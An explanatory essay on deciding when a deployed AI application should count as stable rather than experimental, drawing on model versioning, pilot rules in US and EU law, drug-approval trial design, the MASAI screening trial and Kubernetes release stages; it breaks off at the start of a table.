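# When a Deployed AI Application Should Count as Stable Rather Than Experimental

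## What "experimental" and "stable" mean for an AI application

An AI application is a product or service in which an AI model does part of the work, such as a chatbot on a bank's website, a program that drafts a doctor's notes after a consultation, or a tool that sorts job applications. Organisations that adopt one usually begin with a trial, in which a few people use it and staff check its output. After some weeks or months, somebody has to decide whether the trial is over and others may depend on the application. An AI application keeps changing after it enters service, often through the work of people outside the organisation. This makes it less clear what a good trial has established, and for how long, than it is for a bridge, which opens to traffic as the same structure the engineers tested.

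An application is *experimental* when people already use it but nobody yet has enough experience of its benefits and risks to rely on it. Calling it *stable* is a claim, backed by evidence and continued monitoring, that its behaviour stays within stated limits for a stated use and through stated kinds of change. Applying either definition requires knowing what can change in an application.

### The layers of an application

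A housing association might use an AI assistant to answer tenants' written questions about repairs. The assistant is built on a large language model, a program that produces text and whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer set in training. The association rarely owns the model. It sends each question through a programming interface (API) to a provider, the company that runs the model. Before every question, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "answer only about repairs" and "never promise a date". A retrieval component finds relevant passages in the association's repair handbook and adds them to the question. Tools let the model take actions, such as booking a plumber. Filters block certain questions and answers, and a router may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The tenant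 sees only the user interface. The application also involves people, both tenants, who phrase questions well or badly, and staff, who read the answers and either correct them or approve them unchanged.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how nine model providers and seven hosting companies disclose changes, and sorts those changes by layer. At the model layer, a provider may train the weights further or store them at lower numerical precision to save computing power. The system layer consists of prompts, filters, retrieval, tools and routing. The surface layer includes differences between a provider's own chatbot and its API. A change at any layer can alter what users get while the model's name stays the same. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's GPT-5 models that OpenAI's own API does not, so two customers of the same nominal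 model can see different behaviour. The scheme leaves out users, which is reasonable for a study of disclosure, but a decision about whether an application is stable or experimental has to include them, because an answer that a repairs officer reads before it goes out carries a different risk from the same answer sent straight to the tenant.

Someone may change the system itself, as when the provider retrains the model, the association rewrites the prompt, or an editor corrects the handbook. The surroundings may also change while the system stays the same. A new law might shorten the deadline for urgent repairs, or a hard winter might bring many questions about frozen pipes, which hardly came up in the trial. People may also put the system to a new use, such as when tenants start asking it about rent arrears or the legal department borrows it. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*,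 a paper on the ethics of AI at work, notes that people do not always use technologies as their engineers intended. A version history records, at best, changes to the system, not changes in its surroundings or use.

### Snapshots and aliases

Customers request a model from a provider by name, using either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, is one fixed version. The provider can point an alias, such as gpt-5, at a newer version. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall's reconstruction from its release notes. A customer who wrote that alias into a program in May 2024 and never changed it would have used several different models over time.

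A model's name does not always show whether it is a fixed version or an alias that can move to a different one. Anthropic, for example, has used undated names for fixed versions since its Claude 4.6 generation. Five of the nine providers document a snapshot that customers can pin, and only two publish a central list of the snapshot each alias currently points to.

Pinning a snapshot is therefore sensible, but the snapshot's name identifies only the model, not the filters and hidden instructions the provider has put around it. The customer must also trust the provider to serve the model it names, since Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider confirm that the version served is the version evaluated. Providers also retire snapshots. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, though Amazon's hosting service kept listing it until September. Pinning does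 not rule out *silent updates*, which are changes that reach users without a disclosed version and date.

### Experience too thin to judge by

The notion of experimental status comes from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, whose *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) defines a technology as experimental when there is too little operational experience with it to readily assess its social benefits and risks from that experience. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, met this definition, but a new bridge of a known design does not. Van de Poel concedes that the line is hard to draw and depends on the question one asks. A technology can therefore be experimental in one respect and established in another. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, for example, engineers know a good deal about running reactors but very little about keeping waste safe for 10,000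 years.

David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma. When a technology is new and still easy to change, its effects are uncertain, but by the time they are clear, society may depend on it so heavily that changing it is hard. Van de Poel doubts that better prediction can remove the surprises, so he recommends introducing the technology gradually, in the spirit of Karl Popper's piecemeal social engineering. Under this approach, the people introducing it acknowledge that its use is an experiment, start small, monitor the effects, expand in deliberate steps, and keep the ability to change course or stop. His sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment include that laboratory and field tests come first, that the people in charge contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, and that they avoid becoming locked in to the technology while they are still learning about it.

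Consent is more troublesome. In medicine, patients agree to take part in a trial after being told the risks, and Martin and Schinzinger, in a textbook of engineering ethics, proposed the same principle for new technology. Van de Poel considers the principle inadequate, first because it may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect. Requiring each person's consent would also give every individual a veto, however large the benefit to others. And the information needed for a rational decision may not exist yet, which is what makes the technology experimental. Seeking consent from a representative group doesn't solve the problem, because requiring unanimity would bring back the veto, and it is doubtful whether a majority decision still counts as consent. He instead proposes looser conditions, under which the people exposed receive information, a democratically legitimate body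 approves the experiment, and those exposed can influence it and withdraw from it.

He also requires a reasonable expectation of some benefit, but not a favourable ratio of benefit to risk, because calculating that ratio takes knowledge that is usually missing at the experimental stage. This suggests, as a rough test, that an application stops being experimental when those responsible can quantify its benefits and risks from evidence gathered in use.

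The account needs to be amended to fit AI applications. Experience with a bridge accumulates because the bridge stays the same. If a provider replaces the model behind the housing association's assistant in the tenth month, the first nine months of experience were with a partly different application. Only some of that experience will carry over, and we can't tell how much from the length of time the assistant has been in use.

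### What the label changes in practice

If status were only a description, little would hang on it. But people act on the word. While an application is experimental, those who run it have a strong duty to absorb the harm it does, since they chose to expose others to risks they could not yet describe; one of van de Poel's conditions is that harm be reversible or, failing that, that someone compensate for it. Once it is stable, a user who takes it outside its stated use bears more of the blame. The support owed differs as well. In a trial the operator owes people a quick way to stop it and a route back to the old procedure. For a stable application they can fairly expect notice of changes, continued monitoring and maintenance for some stated period. (Software vendors attach terms of their own to labels such as "preview" and "generally available".)

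Most of the financial benefit comes from relying on the assistant without checking every answer. During the housing association's trial, an officer reads every answer, so the assistant saves little work. The point of calling it stable is to send answers out unread, or to check only one in twenty. But all the evidence so far was collected with the officer checking. If the officer caught nine out of ten bad answers, a low rate of tenant complaints reflects the officer's work as well as the assistant's. Reducing the checks because the assistant is now called stable can therefore make the trial evidence unreliable, unless the association measured the quality of the answers before the officer corrected them.

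### Pilots in American and European law

Two bodies of law already attach consequences to something like experimental status, and they pull in different directions.

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum practices for these uses, including testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, independent review, continued monitoring and a route of appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to document compliance, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, with the certification recorded centrally. The agency must also,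 when possible, give people who may interact with the AI enough notice to opt in or out, and it must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

The conditions put no number on "limited", and there is no performance test for leaving the pilot stage. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) counts a use as operational once an agency actively authorises it or uses it for its work, and agencies have to report on risk management only for fully deployed high-impact uses. An agency moves an application from pilot to operational by using it more widely. These rules also depend on agencies recognising which of their uses are high-impact. Bracken's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that at the end of September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general was still telling the agency to classify such uses better.

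Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers that test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current conditions. The provider must submit a testing plan to the national authority for approval. Where national law allows tacit approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Subjects must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.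 The provider must report serious incidents and is liable for damage. Police tests may go ahead without consent if seeking it would prevent the test, but then neither the test nor its outcome may negatively affect the subjects.

In July 2026 the European Union extended this regime to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regime previously covered uses that the Act lists as high-risk, for example in law enforcement. The rules for the finished systems apply to the listed uses from December 2027 and to AI in products from August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

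An American agency that calls its application a pilot has fewer duties, while a European provider that tests a high-risk system takes on more. The European rule also requires individual consent, which van de Poel thought unworkable. The two positions may be compatible, because he had in mind technologies such as nuclear power, whose risks fall on whole populations. The provider of a single system under test can often list the people it will assess and ask each of them. Article 60 doesn't set a level of performance that a test must reach to succeed. Both legal systems have many rules on how to conduct an experiment but don't specify what evidence should end one.

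### Stable status as a claim with five parts

A claim that an application is stable should be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong, which requires five parts. For the housing association, they might read as follows, with invented figures.

1. **Version.** The named model snapshot, revision 14 of the system prompt, the current filter settings and the repair handbook as of 1 March.
2. **Context of use.** Written questions in English from current tenants about repairs, with answers going to the tenant unread.
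3. **Outcome measured.** Whether the answer puts the repair in the right class of urgency, in the judgement of an experienced repairs officer.
4. **Tolerated failure rate.** At most one wrong answer in 200, and a far stricter limit for gas leaks.
5. **Kinds of change covered.** Weekly corrections to the handbook and rewording of the greeting, but no new model, tool or group of users.

A claim of stability needs to name both a version and the changes it allows to that version. Without the list of changes, the claim would lapse each time someone corrected a typing error in the handbook, and no one could run a service that way. The list can't include every change, because the claim would then extend to systems that nobody has built yet. Operators will be tempted to make the list long, so each entry needs its own evidence that changes of that kind keep the failure rate within its limit. An application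 built on a model alias has no settled version unless the list includes the provider replacing the model, and an operator who cannot see replacements coming will struggle to justify that entry.

A claim this narrow may be of limited help to a buyer who wants to know whether the product is any good. A vendor can test a version and publish the result, but it cannot know every customer's tenants, handbook and staff, so it cannot specify the context of use for them. The same product may be stable in one housing association and experimental in another. This complicates marketing, but it is consistent with van de Poel's remark about reactors and their waste.

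### Unchanging, accurate, always available

In everyday speech, people confuse "stable" with three related ideas. One is *unchanging*. If an accountant freezes every component of a tax assistant in January and the government changes the tax thresholds in April, the assistant will give the same answers in May as before, and they will be wrong. The housing association's assistant, by contrast, may change every week and still perform as claimed.

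An application can be accurate without being stable. Suppose a pharmacy checks a month of translated leaflets and finds 97 per cent of them correct. It has not decided how many errors it would accept, and it has no plan to check again. Because it reaches the translation model through an alias, the model may change, and the 97 per cent figure may not hold after that month. A much less accurate application can be stable if people can plan their work around it. For example, clerks can rely on a tool that consistently finds seven in ten misfiled invoices if they know that they must look for the other three.

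Engineers often use "stable" to mean that a service is always available. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended, from operational monitoring, which checks whether it maintains consistent service. A shop's chatbot could answer every message within two seconds all year, yet start granting refunds that the shop's policy forbids after the provider moves its model alias to a newer model.

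## Choosing the stages of evidence: lessons from drug approval

A housing association that has written out its five-part claim about the repairs assistant still has to decide what to test, in which order, and how many tenants to expose at each step. Drug regulators have faced that problem for decades, and writers on medical AI borrow heavily from their answer. Much of it transfers well, but problems arise because it takes for granted, as is natural for drugs, that the tablet sold in five years will contain the same molecule as the tablet in the trial.

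### From a few dozen people to several thousand

Before any person takes a new drug, its developer tests it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials then give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses they tolerate. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug while the developer looks for early signs of benefit and for common side effects. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in several hundred to several thousand patients. Phase 4 monitors the drug after it goes on sale.

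A drug leaves phase 1 when its developer has found a dose that people can take safely, and phase 2 when the early results justify the cost of a large trial. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the final decision on approval. Under the standard in FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, the developer must supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug has the effect its label claims, under the conditions of use on that label. FDA must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. Approval is therefore a claim about the drug in a stated context of use.

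The trade association BIO counted drug development programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that about 8 per cent of the drugs that entered phase 1 won approval. The share that moved on was 52 per cent in phase 1, 29 per cent in phase 2 and 58 per cent in phase 3. The success rate is lowest in phase 2, when a drug with a plausible mechanism and good laboratory results first has to help patients. If all of an organisation's AI pilots succeed, the pilots may be too easy to pass.

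### Comparing like with like

Patients often recover without help, or feel better because they expect to, and a hopeful doctor may see improvement that isn't there. To deal with this, a randomised trial assigns the drug at random. The two groups then differ only by chance and by treatment, and investigators can calculate how large a difference chance alone would plausibly produce. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is in which group. The investigators fix the main outcome and the analysis in advance so they can't search for a favourable result afterwards.

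Suppose the housing association introduces its assistant in March and finds by June that fewer urgent repairs go astray. The end of winter alone might explain the improvement. If the association instead randomly assigns half of the incoming questions to the assistant and half to officers over the same weeks, the season affects both halves equally. This takes little effort for written questions. Drug regulators sometimes accept a comparison with earlier patients, but the FDA looks for conditions that few office pilots meet, including very similar groups, an objective outcome and an effect too large for bias to explain fully.

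Randomising is harder when the AI advises a professional, because an officer may later use what they learned from the assistant when working without it. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) discusses randomising whole groups of users or sites, or introducing the tool at one site after another and comparing sites that have it with those still waiting. It also argues that a trial of a tool meant to help people should compare people who have the tool with people who don't, because comparing the tool with a doctor doesn't show whether it helps doctors.

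Any of these designs can be ruined if the study is run poorly. FDA may learn nothing from a drug trial if many patients drop out, because those who left probably differ from those who stayed. In an AI pilot, staff who dislike the tool may quietly stop using it, and a survey of the remaining users will then show high satisfaction.

### Measurements that stand in for the outcome

The outcome that matters in medicine is how a patient feels, functions or survives. That can take years to observe, so trials often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker measurement that should predict it, such as whether a tumour shrinks. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, cite the leukaemia drug imatinib, which FDA approved in 2001 based on patients' blood counts. National cancer statistics later showed a dramatic fall in deaths as doctors adopted it. But a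 drug can also improve a surrogate measurement without helping the patient.

Nearly everything that people measure about AI before deployment is a surrogate, including benchmark scores and the share of drafts that staff accept without edits. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that good benchmark performance has rarely led to better patient outcomes or smoother work in prospective tests. In gallbladder surgery, software can outline the nearby anatomy on the surgeon's screen, and its developers can measure how accurate the outlines are. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, better outlines cannot be assumed to mean fewer bile duct injuries, and because major injuries are rare, finding out would probably take many hospitals and long surveillance.

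For the housing association, classifying a repair's urgency correctly is itself a surrogate for the outcome that matters, an engineer reaching a gas leak in time. The surrogate is reasonable as long as dispatchers act on the classification, which the association can check.

### How much worse is "no worse"?

Many AI applications are meant to deliver the same quality with less work, so the natural test is whether they do the job no worse than the present method. No trial can prove two methods exactly equal, so a *non-inferiority trial* starts by fixing a margin, the largest loss of performance its designers will accept as "no worse". The new method passes if the confidence interval for the difference (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) excludes any loss larger than the margin.

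Take an insurer whose clerks send 5 per cent of claims to the wrong department. It will accept a sorting tool that does up to 2 percentage points worse. In a trial with 1,000 claims in each group, the clerks misroute 50 and the tool misroutes 55, a difference of 0.5 points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.055 × 0.945 / 1,000) ≈ 0.010, or 1 point,

and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 1.5 points better to 2.5 points worse. The tool fails, because the data leave room for a loss greater than 2 points. Had the insurer run 3,000 claims through each group and seen the same error rates, the interval would have reached only 1.6 points worse, and the tool would have passed.

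A vendor might accurately report that the smaller trial found "no significant difference", but this is not evidence of equality, because a small enough trial will find no significant difference between almost any two things. The organisation also needs to justify the margin, because it sets how much harm the organisation will accept in exchange for the saving.

The FDA explains that when a new drug proves no worse than an old one, both may work or neither may. The comparison is credible only if the old drug has shown a large and consistent effect in similar patients. Similarly, an employer that finds its new CV-sorting tool no worse than the old one has learned little if nobody ever checked whether the old one picked good candidates. Even if each update is no worse than the last within the allowed margin, a series of updates can add up to a serious decline, which statisticians call bio-creep.

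### One pivotal trial or two

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful phase 3 trials, called pivotal trials because approval depends on them. In February 2026 Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, then head of its centre for biological drugs, announced that the new default would be one such trial plus confirmatory evidence. That evidence might come from laboratory work on the drug's mechanism, a related disease, other drugs of the same class, or records of ordinary use. The law had allowed this since 1997. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that novel approvals were already most commonly based on one study from 2017. Cancer and rare-disease drugs had often needed only one trial, so AJMC, a medical news outlet, expected the change to matter most for common diseases.

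Requiring two trials makes it less likely that an ineffective drug will succeed by luck. At the usual threshold, the chance is 2.5 per cent, or 250 in 10,000, for one trial and about 6 in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025) for two. Prasad and Makary accept this calculation but reply that modern developers seldom test inert substances, because they know the drug's target and can see whether intermediate measurements change. A second trial also doesn't correct a fault that both trials share, such as a comparison with a treatment that doctors no longer use. And a pivotal trial costs somewhere between 30 and 150 million dollars.

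How much the second trial adds depends on how many of the candidates work. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drugs that reach this stage are effective, and a trial passes 90 per cent of effective drugs and 2.5 per cent of ineffective ones. A single trial of each drug would pass 90 effective drugs and about 22 ineffective ones, so a fifth of the successes would be false. Requiring a second success would leave 81 effective drugs and, on average, fewer than one ineffective drug. But if 500 of every 1,000 were effective, a single trial would pass 450 effective drugs and about 12 ineffective ones, so under 3 per cent of the successes would be false. The dispute is therefore largely about how much is known before the trial begins.

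Under FDA's draft guidance of June 2026, the agency may hold a single trial to a stricter threshold than 2.5 per cent when the prior chance of success is low. A company can rely on one trial if it has strong confirmatory evidence, generally from well-controlled trials in related diseases or of related drugs. Without such evidence, the trial itself must be highly persuasive. It should enrol representative patients at many sites, measure an outcome as serious as death or irreversible harm, and give consistent results across subgroups, with little missing data. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) lists what remained unclear, above all when a trial counts as "highly persuasive". Comments on the draft were due by 22 September.

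Former officials objected to how FDA had introduced the single-trial policy. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that Richard Pazdur, the long-serving head of FDA's cancer centre, gave the policy as one reason for leaving. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data lay behind a two-page opinion piece. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the factors in the article reasonable and noted that over half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence, but he wanted far more detail. In BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, a commentator named Grossman worried that FDA now has to explain why one trial isn't enough, whereas companies used to have to explain why it was.

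Prasad and Makary would still consider a second trial for a treatment with a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action", or one that affects a short-term or surrogate outcome. An assistant built on a general-purpose language model and judged by its accuracy over a few weeks fits this description fairly well. Nobody can yet argue from the model's internal workings that it will handle gas leaks correctly, so the prior evidence is thin. The housing association can also repeat its comparison in another district next month for much less than 30 million dollars.

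### What comes to light after approval

Phase 3 trials can't detect every harm. The medical news site MDedge reported that most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 2,000, a trial of 1,000 patients will more likely than not include no cases.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 novel therapeutics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32 per cent had a later safety event. The 123 events comprised 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, according to the reporter Fricker.

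Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so this doesn't mean that a third of approvals were wrong. In the other cases, FDA told doctors what it had learned and the drug stayed in use. Evidence of benefit may hold up better than evidence of safety. In 22 Korean studies of drugs after approval, effectiveness was never judged seriously out of line with the phase 3 trials, according to *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea*, though those studies had no comparison groups. An AI application that is labeled stable after a sound trial will probably keep doing its main job as long as nothing changes. Surprises are more likely to be rare failures that the trial was too small to contain, so a stable label should allow new warnings short of withdrawal.

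### Approval on credit

American drug law also has a status between experimental and established. Under accelerated approval, FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The evidence for that effect must still be substantial. The company normally has to run a confirmatory trial to show the benefit itself, and since 2022 FDA has been able to require that this trial be under way before approval. FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently.

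The record for cancer drugs is mixed. FDA granted accelerated approval to 52 novel ones from 2011 to 2020, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Of these, 33 went on to traditional approval, 11 left the market and eight still had provisional status. FDA later took safety action on 36 of the 52, most often a new warning, at a median of 2.2 years. That share is higher than Downing's, but it includes milder warnings than he counted. Downing also found more safety events among drugs with accelerated approval than among others.

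Eleven of the 52 cases left provisional status without being promoted. The eight unresolved cases show that companies can become comfortable with a provisional label. Companies can also avoid provisional status altogether. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that, over two decades, most of FDA's approvals of adult cancer drugs were regular approvals for wider uses, granted on surrogate endpoints. Few companies will volunteer for provisional status if similar evidence can earn them full status.

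An operator of an AI application could copy this arrangement. The housing association might let the assistant send routine answers without an officer reading them first, based on its accuracy score, and set a deadline for showing that urgent repairs still happen on time. If the deadline passed without that evidence, officers would automatically go back to reading the answers. This automatic return matters most, because by then the officers will have other work and nobody will want to move them.

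### Phases for AI

Park and colleagues, all of them at IBM, made an early and fairly complete attempt to carry the phases over to medical AI.

| Phase | Question for a drug | Counterpart for a medical AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the compound act in cells and animals? | Do users need it, are the data sound, and is the algorithm accurate on stored cases? |
| 1 | Which dose is safe? | Which threshold best balances missed cases against false alarms, and do users understand the output? |
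| 2 | Are there early signs of benefit or harm? | What happens when the intended users try it under controlled conditions? |
| 3 | Does it beat or match current treatment? | Do patients fare better when clinicians have the tool? |
| 4 | What appears in wide use? | Does performance drift, and do new harms appear? |

Under this scheme, testing on stored cases belongs largely to phase 0, so a benchmark score establishes little. The scheme also involves users early, because an AI tool works by changing what somebody decides, and a badly worded warning can do harm even when the prediction behind it is right. The paper acknowledges that the scheme fits adaptive AI poorly, because a change in the model may reopen several phases at once.

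Later proposals try to fix this. Fosset and colleagues keep five phases (development on stored data, a feasibility study, a pilot, a randomised trial and monitoring) but link the last back to the first. A warning sign during monitoring can send the model back for retraining or trigger a new trial. Low-risk models that outsiders have already validated may skip the trials. They object that an ordinary randomised trial takes a year or more, often several, and that the model tested may no longer exist when the results arrive. Medical standards can also change during a trial. When international guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, both the outcome and the comparison treatment would have changed for any trial of a sepsis predictor then in progress.

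Their remedy is the adaptive platform trial, a standing trial with one master protocol in which new versions enter as additional arms and old ones retire. The design suits a hospital network with statisticians on hand, but it doesn't remove the wait for outcomes. In their worked example, engineers recalibrate a sepsis model and test the new version for seven days in silent running, with its alerts hidden from staff. That week can show whether the predicted risks match the cases, but not whether patients survive the month or how nurses respond to the alerts. Their framework covers only models that predict risks, and they regard it as necessary but insufficient for language models, whose answers to the same question can vary.

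*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, divides the work differently for generative AI: evaluation of the base model, evaluation of the product built on it, and monitoring after release. This suits applications like the housing association's, whose provider can test the base model but not the finished assistant. The paper recommends that clinical and development teams set a passing mark for each gate according to the risk, rather than use a universal cut-off. That is sensible, but it lets the people who built the product choose the mark it must reach. Park and colleagues advised that developers should ideally not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases.

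### A trial of 105,934 women, and the next version

Breast screening provides one of the best tests of an AI system in live use. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that procedure or to one in which the program Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

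The investigators released results in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, enough to show that detection had not fallen. In the full trial, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading work, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But detection is a surrogate, since a program could find more cancers by picking up harmless ones. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which come to light after a clear screening, either between rounds or within two years of the last round.

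The trial's margin allowed an increase of up to 20 per cent in interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading passed because the upper limit, 1.18, is below 1.20. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the interval includes 1. A 20 per cent increase over the rate in the comparison group would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women. The trial was barely large enough to rule that out, because its almost 106,000 participants had only about 175 interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups.

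This is excellent evidence about Transpara 1.7, but the maker, ScreenPoint Medical, had version 2.1 ready for clinical use in December 2024. That was about when the last women in the trial completed two years of follow-up, and more than a year before the main result appeared. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records another clearance for version 2.1.0 on 14 August 2026. FDA cleared it as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, which doesn't require another trial like MASAI. The record shows no authorised change plan, which would let the maker carry out specified updates without a new application.

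The version in the trial is older than the newest one on sale, which has a changed architecture and more varied training data, according to Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. They ran both versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018, for which they already knew who had developed cancer. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the old version gave the top score to 642 and the new one to 689, a clear improvement on average.

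However, eleven of those 737 cancers fell from the top score to a lower one with the new version. Among 200 interval cancers, the number with the top score barely changed, from 90 to 89, but 23 had risen into the top group and 24 had dropped out. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist instead of two would have read the images of each cancer that dropped out. The new version also gave the top score to 963 healthy women whom radiologists had once recalled by mistake, up from 774. Larsen and colleagues think the new version might find even more cancers than MASAI did, but they say the net benefit in practice is unknown, since no radiologist in their study worked with either version's output. All the images also came from one manufacturer's machines.

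### Does a changing product break the analogy?

An obvious objection to borrowing from drug approval is that a molecule stays fixed while an AI application changes. The application's effect also depends on who uses it. A radiologist who trusts its score too much may miss what the program misses, and one who ignores the score gains nothing. A drug's effect can vary too, even though the molecule stays the same. Patients skip doses, doctors prescribe for the wrong disease, and, as Park and colleagues point out, antibiotics become less effective as bacteria grow resistant.

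Drug regulators already have a good way to handle products that change. Many modern drugs are proteins made by living cells, and a manufacturer that moves to a larger tank or a new factory may get a slightly different protein. Under the 2004 international guideline ICH Q5E, the manufacturer compares the structure, purity and biological activity of the old and new products. It must show that they are highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and that existing knowledge is good enough to predict that any remaining difference will do no harm. If the laboratory comparison leaves real doubt, the manufacturer runs animal or human studies, but most such changes don't need another phase 3 trial.

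A company that wants to sell an approved drug for another disease generally needs a new trial, even though the drug hasn't changed. The FDA may accept the old trials as confirmatory evidence if the diseases are closely related, such as infections by similar bacteria in different parts of the body. The housing association could treat new uses of its assistant the same way. Its evidence on repairs would lend some support to using the assistant for questions about communal cleaning, but hardly any for questions about rent arrears, where the mistakes and their consequences are of a different kind.

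Larsen and colleagues in effect carried out a comparability study for software. It had one advantage that no drug study could have, because they could test both versions on the same women, years later, at no risk. This answers much of the objection for a narrow program with one numerical output and a large archive of cases whose outcomes are known.

The reply is much weaker for an assistant built on a language model. Comparability works for proteins because chemists know which measurements predict what the drug will do in a patient. Nobody knows the equivalent measurements for language models, and a new version can score higher on every benchmark but handle one kind of question worse. A drug manufacturer also knows when its process has changed, whereas the housing association may not hear that its provider has altered the model. Stored cases also help less because a conversation has more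 than one turn. If the new version answers the opening question differently, the tenant's next stored message responds to an answer the new version didn't give.

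## Deciding what the stable label promises: lessons from software releases

Software developers have spent decades labelling products that change every few weeks, unlike approved drugs, which mostly stay the same. Users can tell from the label how finished a program is, what may still change and how much warning they will get before the maker withdraws it. An *alpha* version is early and often incomplete. A *beta* is close to finished and goes to outside users who expect some faults. *General availability* (GA) means the maker considers the program ready for real work and supports it. *Long-term support* (LTS) means the maker repairs one version for years without adding features. Vendors use these words loosely, but some open-source projects have written down what each one requires.

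### Kubernetes: finish the work before beta

Kubernetes is an open-source system that companies use to run programs across many computers. Other software controls it through APIs, and each API version's name shows its stage, as in v1beta1. According to Kubernetes' *API Overview*, alpha versions are off unless an administrator turns them on, and the project may drop them at any time without notice. Beta versions are well tested and safe to turn on, but their details may still change, so the project advises against using them in production. Stable versions remain in all later releases with the same Kubernetes major version number, and the developers have no plans for a new major version that would remove them.

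The criteria for moving up are stricter than the usual sense of "beta" suggests. Kubernetes' *KEP-5241* (2025) requires a feature to have all its functions, security, monitoring and tests before it reaches beta, and its developers must have fixed every problem they know of. The only valid criterion for general availability is that they have resolved any problems found during beta. Promotion itself should involve no significant changes. The rules are this strict because most beta features are on by default in working systems around the world, so an unfinished feature would be tested on those systems. Skipping beta would be just as irresponsible, because administrators need a way to switch a feature off when it first goes into real use. Capabilities added later get a separate switch and go through the stages on their own.

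Many AI teams instead leave monitoring until the launch, then switch to a cheaper model and a wider audience on the same day. If the housing association followed the Kubernetes rule, its assistant would keep the same prompt, model and filters when it moved from trial to stable status, and the only change would be that officers no longer read every answer.

How much notice Kubernetes must give users before removing something also depends on the stage. If the rule sets both a length of time and a number of releases, whichever is longer applies.

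| What the project removes | Alpha | Beta | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
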